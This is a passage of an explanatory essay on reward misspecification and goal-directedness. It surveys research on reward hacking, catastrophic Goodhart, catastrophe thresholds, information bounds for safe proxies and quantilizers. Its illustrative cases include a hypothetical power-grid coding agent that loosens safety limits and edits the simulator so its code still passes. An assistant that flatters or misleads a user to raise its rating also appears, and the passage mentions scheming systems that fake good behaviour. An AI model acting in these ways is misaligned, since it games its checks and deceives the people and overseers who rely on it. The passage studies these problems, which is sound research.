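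The rule works well on the mountain. The proxy's arrow and the true arrow are only 5 degrees apart in the triangle that shows the robot's share of days in each state. A robot that starts with random choices improves until it keeps climbing, and the proxy gains 8.6 per unit of distance over the last stretch before that point. Further training would move the robot towards staying on the slope, with a gain of only 0.57 per unit. The rule stops training when the gain falls below about 1.4, so the robot ends with the policy that keeps climbing, which is the best one under the true objective. The result would be the same if the designer had overestimated the angle at anything up to 32 degrees.

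In the paper's randomly generated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it stops when any reward within the angle might start to fall, and the true reward is usually still rising then. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, and less where the angle was small. If the designer underestimates the angle θ, the agent may in the worst case do as badly as it would have without the rule.

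### Which proxies are safe to optimise at all?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make no assumption about the path that training takes. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that the first is strictly better by the proxy and the second is strictly better by the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and switching between policies in the set cannot increase the proxy reward while reducing the true reward.

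Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If it counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be either hackable or unhackable. Suppose it scores every room at 1. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is unhackable. If they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic and bedroom, with a true value of 2.5, above a clean kitchen, with a true value of 3.

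These verdicts assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, which was safe, becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 by both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher by the proxy but lower by the true reward.

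Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. The argument is simple if the agent may toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy. An unhackable pair must agree on some best policy and some worst policy. Any other policy earns the same true reward as some mixture of those two, and the same proxy reward as some mixture of them. If these mixtures were different, one halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards give the same ranking. The result also holds if you consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.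 But for a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the one optimal for that proxy and a reference policy.

This result is consistent with the 2d bound, though it sounds much worse for proxies. The three-line proof works for any pair of policies in which the proxy ranks the first at least as high as the second, so moving from the second to the first can never lower the true value by more than 2d. Practically every proxy therefore has reversals, but they are tiny when d is tiny. Skalse and colleagues propose a weaker notion of hacking, which counts a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some ε. With ε = 2d, a proxy that stays within d of the true reward has no reversals that count as hacking.

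They also admitted that their definition was arguably too strict, because it treats both directions of disagreement between proxy and true reward alike. A policy with low proxy reward and high true reward is usually no threat; for example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and noted that nobody had yet rigorously established that power-seeking makes even slight misspecification potentially catastrophic.

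### Errors without a limit

The bound is useless if the error can be arbitrarily large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study that case. They write the proxy score of an output as U = V + X, where V is its true utility and X is the error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while normally distributed quantities are light-tailed.

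One way to model optimisation is to draw many outputs, keep only those that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold. Each score is true utility plus error, and we assume for now that the two are independent. If both are normal with the same spread, an output that scores 10 points above average gets, on average, 5 of those points from true utility, so raising the threshold raises true utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and utility is not, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary output. In the limit, the selected outputs are no better than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their model it only removes the gain from optimising and leaves nobody worse off than before.

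A KL penalty doesn't help when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. A policy can put a small probability, c/t, on outputs that score above t, which adds at least about c to the average score. As t grows, the KL divergence from the original model shrinks to zero, because such outputs were not very rare under the heavy-tailed distribution. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with the same true utility as the original model.

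Even a light-tailed error can cancel the benefit of selection if it is not independent of true utility. In one of their counterexamples, true utility is normally distributed with a spread of 1. The error has a spread of 2 for outputs whose true utility is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, but nearly all the highest scores go to outputs in the middle range, because only their scores can be raised by error. Under strong selection, the true utility of the selected outputs therefore falls back to the overall average.

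To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. However, earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that true quality falls when a model optimises too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, in which case light tails in a reward model offer little reassurance.

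### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile, and Grace disputes this. We can represent both positions with the budget that Alice's assistant divides between taste (a) and nutrition (b). Alice's true utility is ln a + ln b, but the assistant maximizes the proxy ln a + w ln b, where w is the weight it gives to nutrition. It therefore spends a share w/(1 + w) of the budget on nutrition.

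| Weight on nutrition, w | Share spent on nutrition | Loss in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.24 |
| 0 | towards 0% | no limit |

Grace's example of an AI that values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy belongs in the second row. Getting a weight wrong by a tenth does almost no harm, and even halving it does only modest damage. The 2d bound can't show this, because the error grows without limit as b approaches zero, but that error is harmless because the proxy also gives those states terrible scores. A missing component, such as boredom, belongs in the last row, since leaving something out sets its weight to zero. If Yudkowsky means a missing component and Grace means a small error in every score, they can both be right.

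Their real disagreement is about which kind of error a trained system will have. Grace's comparison with generated faces seems a good reason to doubt that anything as central as boredom would be missing altogether, but a weaker reason to trust a proxy that is right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. An image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the picture with the highest possible face score, so its successes are evidence of accuracy on average. Grace guesses that developers could make large errors very uncommon, but that would help little under strong optimisation. If answer C in Gans's example were ten times rarer at the start, its share of the model's answers would pass half at λ = 0.0036 instead of 0.0063, and would still approach 100% as λ went to zero.

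## When is the loss a catastrophe?

A large regret can mean that an agent ruined something or only that it missed an opportunity. In the three invented cases below, the designer would get 100 without any agent.

| What the agent does | Best possible value | Value achieved | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up medical research a little, when it could have cured several diseases | 200 | 110 | 90 |
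| Wrecks most of a city, when it could have improved the traffic | 105 | 15 | 90 |
| Knocks over a vase while tidying up | 105 | 99.9 | 5.1 |

The research agent and the agent that wrecked the city have the same regret, though the designer should be glad of the first and horrified by the second. Hackability doesn't distinguish them either, because it concerns only how two rewards rank policies. A bound on regret rules out harm only if the bound is no larger than what an ideal agent would add. An ideal agent would add 5 in the city, so if these are average rewards, the 2d bound guarantees that the designer is no worse off only when d is at most 2.5.

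Normalised regret can be very small even when the outcome is a disaster, because it also depends on the worst attainable value, the one a capable and malicious agent would bring about. If that value is −10,000 for the city, wrecking most of the city loses 90 points out of a possible 10,105, so the normalised regret is below 0.01.

### From no agent to a world nobody shaped

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points: the baseline value, with no agent deployed, and the orthogonal value, which is the true reward to expect from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent has moved things from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value:

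degree of catastrophe = (baseline value − value achieved) / (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Performance is η-catastrophic if this degree is at least η, a number between 0 and 1. If the orthogonal value is 0 in the invented cases, wrecking the city is catastrophic to degree 0.85 and breaking the vase to degree 0.001. The research agent beat the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree.

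The scale only makes sense if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases because the present world already reflects what people want. People have long worked to improve it and will keep doing so. They also evolved here, so their needs match some of what the world already provided, such as oxygen in the air.

They calculate both values for a small grid world with one spot the designer likes and another she dislikes. Human activity has already brought the state close to the liked spot and keeps moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. A path that ignores the designer's tastes is worth 0 on average, since it is as likely to pass near one spot as the other. An agent that achieved 3.9, halfway between the two values, would therefore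 be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

They admit that nobody would call anything that happens on such a grid a catastrophe, so they turn to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city and is considering bringing in an AI helper. The world is 1,000 blocks long, wide and high, and there are 440 kinds of block. To find the orthogonal value, you take the random sequence of states with the shortest computer program among those independent of the player's preferences. A 12-symbol Python program can fill every cell with a random block, and another short program can fill the whole world with air.

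Either way the city is gone. Marklund and colleagues argue that no program of 12 symbols could describe a beautiful park or a sophisticated building. Such a program couldn't describe what the player most detests either. In their example, the worst city for a player with a phobia of spiders is one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case, which seems right for an agent that is indifferent to the player rather than malicious. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could construct a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest program of all, though Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

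The definition's use of expected values is a more practical limitation. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent has a 10% chance of destroying the city, which yields 0, and a 90% chance of raising its value to 120. The expected value is 108, so the agent counts as beneficial. A designer unwilling to accept a 10% risk of destruction would have to consider the spread of outcomes as well as the average, or assign destruction a much lower reward.

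Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define catastrophe without a baseline. They call an agent's value function catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level, whichever optimisation method the agent uses. The function is η-catastrophic if human value ends up at or below η, which is now a chosen level of value. η may be higher than the level people have today, so an agent with an η-catastrophic value function could still improve the world.

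Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The agent agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so a strong optimiser causes the crash. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the proxy is allowed to be wrong about even one state. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a test that tolerated an error in one of them would let such a proxy through. But the existence of a catastrophic proxy doesn't mean that training would produce it, so a designer would want to know how an ordinary, reasonably informed proxy performs.

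### The information in a safe objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* answers that question for every proxy at once, by asking how much a proxy must convey about the designer's preferences before it is safe to maximise. The events in its model happen in this order:

1. The designer fixes a proxy reward, without knowing exactly how the world works.
2. The agent learns how the world works, including what each policy would lead to.
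3. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
4. The designer judges the outcome by the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1.

Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. The alternative is to score the actions directly, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people. Designers want consequentialist rewards because, with them, designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

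The paper has an earlier version of the two reference points, based on two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy, such as that of the untrained robot that falls over, depends on neither the world nor the designer's preferences. The best expected true reward of any such policy is the contemporary value, which Marklund and colleagues think of as the designer's situation before any AI. An uninformed reward function is also unrelated to the world and the preferences, but a fully informed agent maximises it. The best expected true reward from maximising any such function is the primordial value. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to 0, the value of a world with nothing in it that the designer cares about, and that the contemporary value is well above it. They count any performance below a safety threshold between the two as catastrophic.

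The later paper calls this sort of definition problematic because it relies on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world, which isn't obvious. The orthogonal value avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve an agent.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of ignorance with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acts at random, it will struggle to get even one code change accepted. Suppose instead that it very competently maximises a proxy that rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent earns an excellent proxy reward while putting the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.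 The designer could patch this loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information in a safe proxy. They measure it in bits by the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which is never more than the length of the message from which the agent builds the proxy, if that length is fixed. If the agent's expected true reward is at least the safety threshold t, then under assumptions discussed below:

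information in the proxy ≥ D(t, s) / attainability

The small term s is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability t and the other with probability s:

D(t, s) = t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))

D is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so if one outcome in 1,024 is safe, D is about 10.

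The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an agent which knows the world and tries to produce that outcome will succeed, averaged over all the worlds the designer considers possible. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If even that outcome is usually out of reach, pointing the agent to a single safe outcome isn't enough. The proxy must also rank safe outcomes second, third and so on, for a total of about 1 divided by the attainability.

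### A toy case with four groups

The proof is easiest to follow in a special case from the paper. Every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. Each outcome also has a 1 in 4 chance of being attainable, independently of whether it is safe. We get the same situation if we divide the outcomes at random into four groups and then choose one group at random to be the attainable one.

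The agent learns which group of outcomes is attainable and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which group that will be when she chooses the proxy, so it must rank a safe outcome highest in each of the four groups. If she has no information to guide her choice, the top outcome in each group is no better than a random one, and the agent is safe with probability 1/1,024.

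If she wants the agent to be safe at least half the time, the proxy must carry at least D(0.5, 1/1,024) for each group, which is almost exactly 4 bits. Pointing to a safe outcome takes 10 bits, so doing it half the time takes an average of 5, and the requirement falls by 1 bit because it doesn't matter which half. Across four groups, the proxy must therefore carry at least 16 bits. It would need 40 for the agent to be always safe.

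An agent that picks a policy at random might be safe 90% of the time without any information. The paper assumes that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. This can be true even when nearly all outcomes are unsafe, because most policies may lead to the few safe ones. In the power grid, for example, most things a clumsy programmer might do would not cause a blackout.

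### Half a billion bits

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a small term of 2^-1000 and an attainability of one in a million, D is 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 bits, so the proxy must carry at least 499 million bits, or about 62 megabytes. The result depends heavily on the small term and the attainability, as the table below shows for the same threshold. The first column gives the small term, which in the toy case is the chance that a random outcome is safe.

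| Small term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 7 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 1 in 2^1000 | 1 in 10 | 4,990 bits (0.6 kilobytes) |
| 1 in 2^1000 | 1 in a million | 499 million bits (62 megabytes) |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 1 in a million | 4 × 10^18 bits (500,000 terabytes) |

A chance of 2^-1000 sounds absurdly small, but complex worlds produce such numbers easily. With 440 kinds of block, it is about the chance that 114 random blocks in Minecraft match a given plan, and 114 blocks make a modest hut. (Many different huts would do, which raises the chance.)

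Whether 62 megabytes is a lot depends on how the designer conveys her preferences. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so she would need about half a billion choices. As plain text, 62 megabytes is about a hundred novels, far less than developers use to train a language model. Most of that training text, however, adds no new information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one could take terabytes. A list of millions or billions of safe outcomes would then be impractically long. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough to find a safe one. D reaches terabytes only if safe records are about as rare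 as in the last row of the table. That may be true if "all possible records" includes every string of random characters, but it is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent that learned the designer hates a blackout on Tuesday could infer nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. Real preferences about similar outcomes are related, and every method of learning a reward relies on generalising from some cases to others.

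Theorem 2 allows limited generalisation. It divides the outcomes into known cells. The true reward is the same for every outcome in a cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of the most attainable cell instead of that of a single outcome. A cell is at least as easy to reach as any outcome in it, so the bound shrinks or stays the same.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the 499 million bits would barely shrink. If similar outcomes are attainable in the same worlds, an agent that can't reach one outcome in a cell can't reach the others either, so the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. At the opposite extreme, suppose a cell contains a million outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the 499 million bits fall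 to about 790.

The truth presumably lies between the two extremes, but some cells look very easy to reach. In almost any world, an agent could produce some future record in which it switches itself off on the first day, although it could hardly ever produce a particular one, because it doesn't control what everyone else does that day. If those records are all worth about the same, they form a cell with an attainability close to 1, and the minimum is no more than about 500 bits. A proxy that rewards switching off at once may be safe but is useless. The theorem is more convincing for ambitious objectives, where the agent has to bring about something that might be impossible in one world and easy in another.

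It also assumes that the set of results the agent can reach is independent of the designer's preferences. This probably isn't quite true, because people have built much of the world to make good results easier to get than bad ones. But it may be close to true for an agent capable enough to ignore those arrangements.

The proxy never changes after the agent starts learning about the world. In the toy case, the designer needs information about every group only because she can't wait to see which one is attainable. If she could, she would need 499 bits instead of 499 million. Marklund and colleagues mention several ways to keep updating a proxy: the designer can comment on the agent's behaviour, the agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can look for evidence of her wishes in the environment. They leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

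Finally, the agent is a perfect maximiser that knows everything relevant about the world. The theorem also depends on how the agent breaks ties. If its proxy gave every outcome the same score, the agent might reasonably take the first option available. It would then be following an uninformed policy, which is safe in this model, and the theorem would be false. The paper rules this out by having the agent break ties between outcomes, using a fixed list, before it considers policies. The agent therefore pursues a particular outcome even when its proxy gives it no reason to prefer one.

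Most current systems are further from this ideal. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy them with fixed parameters, so they don't explicitly maximise anything in use. Some researchers worry that the systems might still behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues say it is an open problem under what conditions such systems are safe.

### Goldilocks' law

A proxy that is catastrophic to maximise can still be useful if the agent optimises it only a little. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. In their model, the agent starts with the uninformed policies that have the highest expected true reward, all equally likely. It then reweights them by their expected proxy reward, using the same formula as in Gans's example, with optimisation pressure in place of 1/λ. At zero pressure, the agent achieves the contemporary value. As the pressure rises,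 it comes closer to taking whichever of these policies has the highest proxy reward.

By Theorem 3, however small the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit lets the agent beat the contemporary value at some positive pressure. This requires only that the starting policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out to differ in true reward.

Suppose a designer has two starting policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and can't tell which is which. Choosing at random gives an expected true reward of 0.5. If the proxy equals the true reward, a pressure of 1 shifts the probabilities to about 45% and 55%, which raises the expected true reward to 0.51. If the proxy also contains random noise, it will sometimes favour the worse policy, but at very low pressure the noise cancels out on average and the gain remains. The proof shows that the first increase in pressure raises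 the true reward in proportion to the variance among the starting policies, which is 0.01 here. At higher pressure the noise no longer cancels out, because the agent picks the policies whose scores the noise has raised the most.

This result is too weak to serve as a method for building safe AI. The proof constructs its proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding unrelated noise. A proxy with a systematic error could rank the two starting policies in the wrong order and do harm from the first increase in pressure. The theorem also doesn't specify how much pressure is right, and the gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues point out that the usual ways of limiting pressure, such as a KL penalty or early stopping, also limit what the system can achieve.

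Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation, and mention quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring share of the available actions instead of taking the best one. For example, a railway might have 20 switches and a proxy that scores every setting correctly except one, which causes a crash but gets the highest score. A maximiser always chooses that setting. A quantilizer that chooses evenly from the top-scoring 1% of settings has about 10,000 to choose from, so it causes the crash about once in 10,000 tries and otherwise picks a good setting. The protection weakens as errors become more common near the top. If a tenth of the top 1% caused crashes, the quantilizer would cause a crash about once in every ten tries.

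### Safe by assumption

The agent in these theorems chooses a different policy for each world it might find itself in, always the one that leads to the best result by its proxy, so it can't just follow a rule written on a card, as the robot on the slope can. This goal-directed behaviour is what makes the information bound so large, because the best result by the proxy has to be safe in every world the agent can adapt to, including those the designer never thought about. Where the theorems' assumptions hold, pursuing a fixed goal with enough competence is sufficient for catastrophe, even if the goal contains millions of bits of accurate information about what people want.

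The theorems can't show that goal-directedness is necessary. Marklund and colleagues write that in their model the risk comes from extraordinary competence and that random or simple behaviour is safe, but this follows from their definition of catastrophe. The safety threshold is never higher than the contemporary value, which is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve, so that policy can't count as catastrophic however bad its results are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a baseline value that removes this guarantee by comparing the agent with no agent at all. As the paper notes, random actions could do great damage in some environments.

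## Does searching for the highest-scoring action make an agent goal-directed?

The agent in the catastrophe theorems compares all the policies open to it and follows the one with the highest expected score. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah concluded that searching for the highest-scoring action is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be goal-directed. He wrote that an agent is intuitively goal-directed if it searches over actions and chooses the one that best achieves some measure of "goodness", but he had exceptions in mind.

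### Three programs play noughts and crosses

Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One, the planner, uses minimax to choose a move from the rules and the current position. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other, the table, stores a move for every position. Both play identically, but Shah finds only the planner intuitively goal-driven.

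The scorer is a program halfway between them. It stores a number for every position: 1 if it can force a win from there under the normal rules, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if its opponent can force a win. On its turn, it compares the positions it could reach in one move and picks the one with the highest number. It therefore searches over actions, but somebody else has already worked out which positions are good.

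Suppose each program plays crosses and has the top-left and top-middle squares, while its opponent has the middle-left and centre squares. All three programs mark the top-right square and win. Shah then reverses the rule for winning, so that three in a row loses. We could instead keep the original rule and swap the buttons, so that the buttons for the left column mark the right column and vice versa. If we tell the programs about each change, the planner can use both pieces of information. The scorer can use the new button layout, because it looks at where each button leads, but its stored numbers still reflect the old rule. The table can't use either piece of information.

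| Program | Normal game | Three in a row loses | Left and right buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | wins | marks another square and can avoid losing | presses the top-left button and wins |
| Scorer | wins | marks the top-right square and loses | presses the top-left button and wins |
| Table | wins | marks the top-right square and loses | presses the top-right button, which now points to an occupied square |

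Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed if you can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. The planner fits, with the goal of winning by whatever rules apply. The scorer also fits, with the goal of getting three in a row, even though it loses the reversed game. When the buttons change, it presses a different one and still gets its row. Like the agent that followed the wrong bot around the coloured spheres, it competently pursues the wrong goal.

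So the button swap is a better test than Shah's reversal of whether a program has a goal. The reversal shows which goal a program has. But the table also makes three in a row in the reversed game, and only because its stored moves happen to lead there.

Someone could insist that the table has the goal of playing the moves it contains, which it achieves perfectly. Shah excludes goals like that, though he admits he doesn't know how to define the exclusion in theory. He has to exclude some goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

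### What the score is about

One of Shah's exceptions is an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A. It can search by scoring every action and choosing the one with the highest score. But renaming its actions changes its behaviour even when they lead to the same outcomes, while changing the outcomes and keeping the names has no effect on what it does.

A commenter on Shah's post proposed requiring that the score not depend on how the program represents its options, and asked whether any counterexample would remain after this change. The requirement would also exclude his own example, in which a program searches for a policy that scores well on a random objective. The program stops as soon as one of its registers holds a particular value and outputs whatever policy it is considering at the time.

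Route-finding software searches for the highest-scoring action, but it may not be goal-directed. It compares many routes and displays the one with the shortest driving time. The score depends on the route, but not on anything that happens after the software displays it, so getting the driver to follow the advice would not raise the score. If the software instead scored each possible display by how soon the driver would really arrive, learning which displays drivers obey would help it find higher-scoring ones, and the best might be a display that exaggerates the traffic on other roads.

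The score therefore has to be about what the agent's own action causes in the world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses "goal-directed" in this sense, to describe a system "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

Agents that get their aims from someone else are harder to classify. Suppose Alice's assistant estimates how highly she would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Researchers call such an agent approval-directed. Shah originally treated search as sufficient for goal-directedness, but withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that approval is a kind of goodness and that this agent searches for it. He also added a note saying that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because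 it is looking at some other agent.

Another commenter asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. Shah replied that he now broadly agreed and would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", but still saw a meaningful distinction. If Alice stops caring about vegetables, the approval-directed assistant stops serving them, whereas her change of mind is an obstacle for an assistant whose own goal is that she eats vegetables.

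It also matters which rating the assistant uses, even if it searches the same actions for the highest approval. An assistant that uses the rating Alice would give after careful thought gains nothing by flattering her. But if it uses the rating she will actually enter tomorrow, its score depends on a future event that it can influence by pleasing her, misleading her or entering the rating in her place.

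### How far ahead the agent looks

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, reviewed the literature on goal-directedness with two co-authors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the five properties that the review found:

- The possible goals form a restricted class, so that not everything counts as one.
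- Assuming a goal helps to explain and predict what the system does.
- The system adapts to changes in its environment so that it keeps pursuing the goal.
- It considers the long-term consequences of its actions.
- The more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it achieves its goal.

Efficiency here is different from ability. A weak chess player may be trying to win just as much as a strong one, and most writers require only enough ability for an observer to recognise the goal.

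The idea that goal-directed agents look far ahead comes mainly from writers on AI alignment. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever for food that arrives a second later. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves looking far ahead off its list of properties. The post treats far-sighted agents as more dangerous than near-sighted ones but not as more goal-directed, because the two may differ only in a single discount parameter.

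The discount factor alone can determine whether an assistant acquires resources first. Suppose it can earn 1 point a day starting today, or spend 100 days acquiring money and computers and then earn 10 points a day. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, starting today is worth 10 points in total and acquiring resources first is worth less than 0.003. With a factor of 0.999, starting today is worth 1,000 points and acquiring resources first is worth about 9,050. The assistant switches to acquiring resources first once the factor passes 0.977, even though it searches over the same two plans and each plan earns the same points per day as before.

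Shah's empowerment test, which checks whether an agent acquires power and resources, identifies only some goal-directed agents. The planner fails it however far ahead it looks, because its model of the world contains only the board. The nearest thing to power on the board is a fork, a position with two open threats when the opponent can block only one. The planner makes a fork when that wins the game. After the reversal it has no reason to, because each open threat is now a square it must avoid, but the table keeps making forks. Gathering power is evidence of a goal when the agent stops doing so once power no longer helps.

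### Goals without a stored score

Humans are evidence that an agent can pursue goals without searching for the highest-scoring action. Shah writes that many humans are goal-directed although "there is no goal baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions. Something similar may be true of mice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe an experiment in which El-Gaby and colleagues found that mouse brains encode how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

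Joe Carlsmith examines the human case in more detail in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. An agent has clean goal-directedness if its thinking divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it, where the engine includes a model of the world and the ability to plan. The same engine could pursue a different goal. The planner is like this, since minimax stays the same when the rule for winning changes. In messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to separate the goals from the means, beliefs or abilities.

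Carlsmith suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. People can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try once it's described to them, which suggests they have a general engine. But a person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves grabbing one. An experienced bond trader may do better with rules of thumb than with explicit reasoning, though the same rules would work badly in another market.

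Carlsmith also imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages, and the other loves the work. He expects the advocate to do the job worse, because horror and pity would distract him. A clean agent's reason for doing a job would not affect how well it could do it.

It is unclear which kind of agent will come out of training. Carlsmith thinks varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, whereas the need to be fast in a narrow range of situations favours local heuristics. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to certain changes in the game, so it plausibly has the goal of winning to some extent, but it is brittle in other ways. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to stay partly messy.

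Messy agents aren't necessarily safe. Carlsmith points to humans, who seek power without having tidy goals. But messiness makes it harder to correct a goal without disturbing everything else. It also makes it harder to say what it would mean for a goal to be *slightly* wrong, because no single part of the agent contains the error. Carlsmith lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that thinking about alignment could be substantially misguided.

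### How large a table would need to be

A big enough table could pass the tests that the small one failed. Suppose the players may declare any patterns of three squares to be the winning ones. There are 84 ways to choose three squares out of nine, so there are 2^84 possible sets of winning patterns, or about 2 × 10^25 games. A table with a section for each game would play as well as the planner in all of them without ever searching. But it would be far too large for all the world's computers to store, while the planner only has to read the list of winning patterns.

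One commenter on Shah's post suggested that creating the table, or even specifying it, involves goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal determines which of the possible moves are stored, but replied that this goal need not be inside the AI system or be long-term.

The scorer's numbers are also the stored results of somebody's earlier search. Using stored results can work in much harder games too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. The network plays Go very well even without that search. The practical question is how much a system can do with stored results before a change in circumstances requires new ones.

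### Does it matter what is inside?

The planner and the impossibly large table would behave alike in every version of the game. Shimi once argued that two such systems must be equally goal-directed. He reasoned that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed to predict whether it will be safe and useful, which depends only on what it does. He concluded that the definition of goal-directedness should also depend only on behaviour, meaning everything the system would do in every possible situation.

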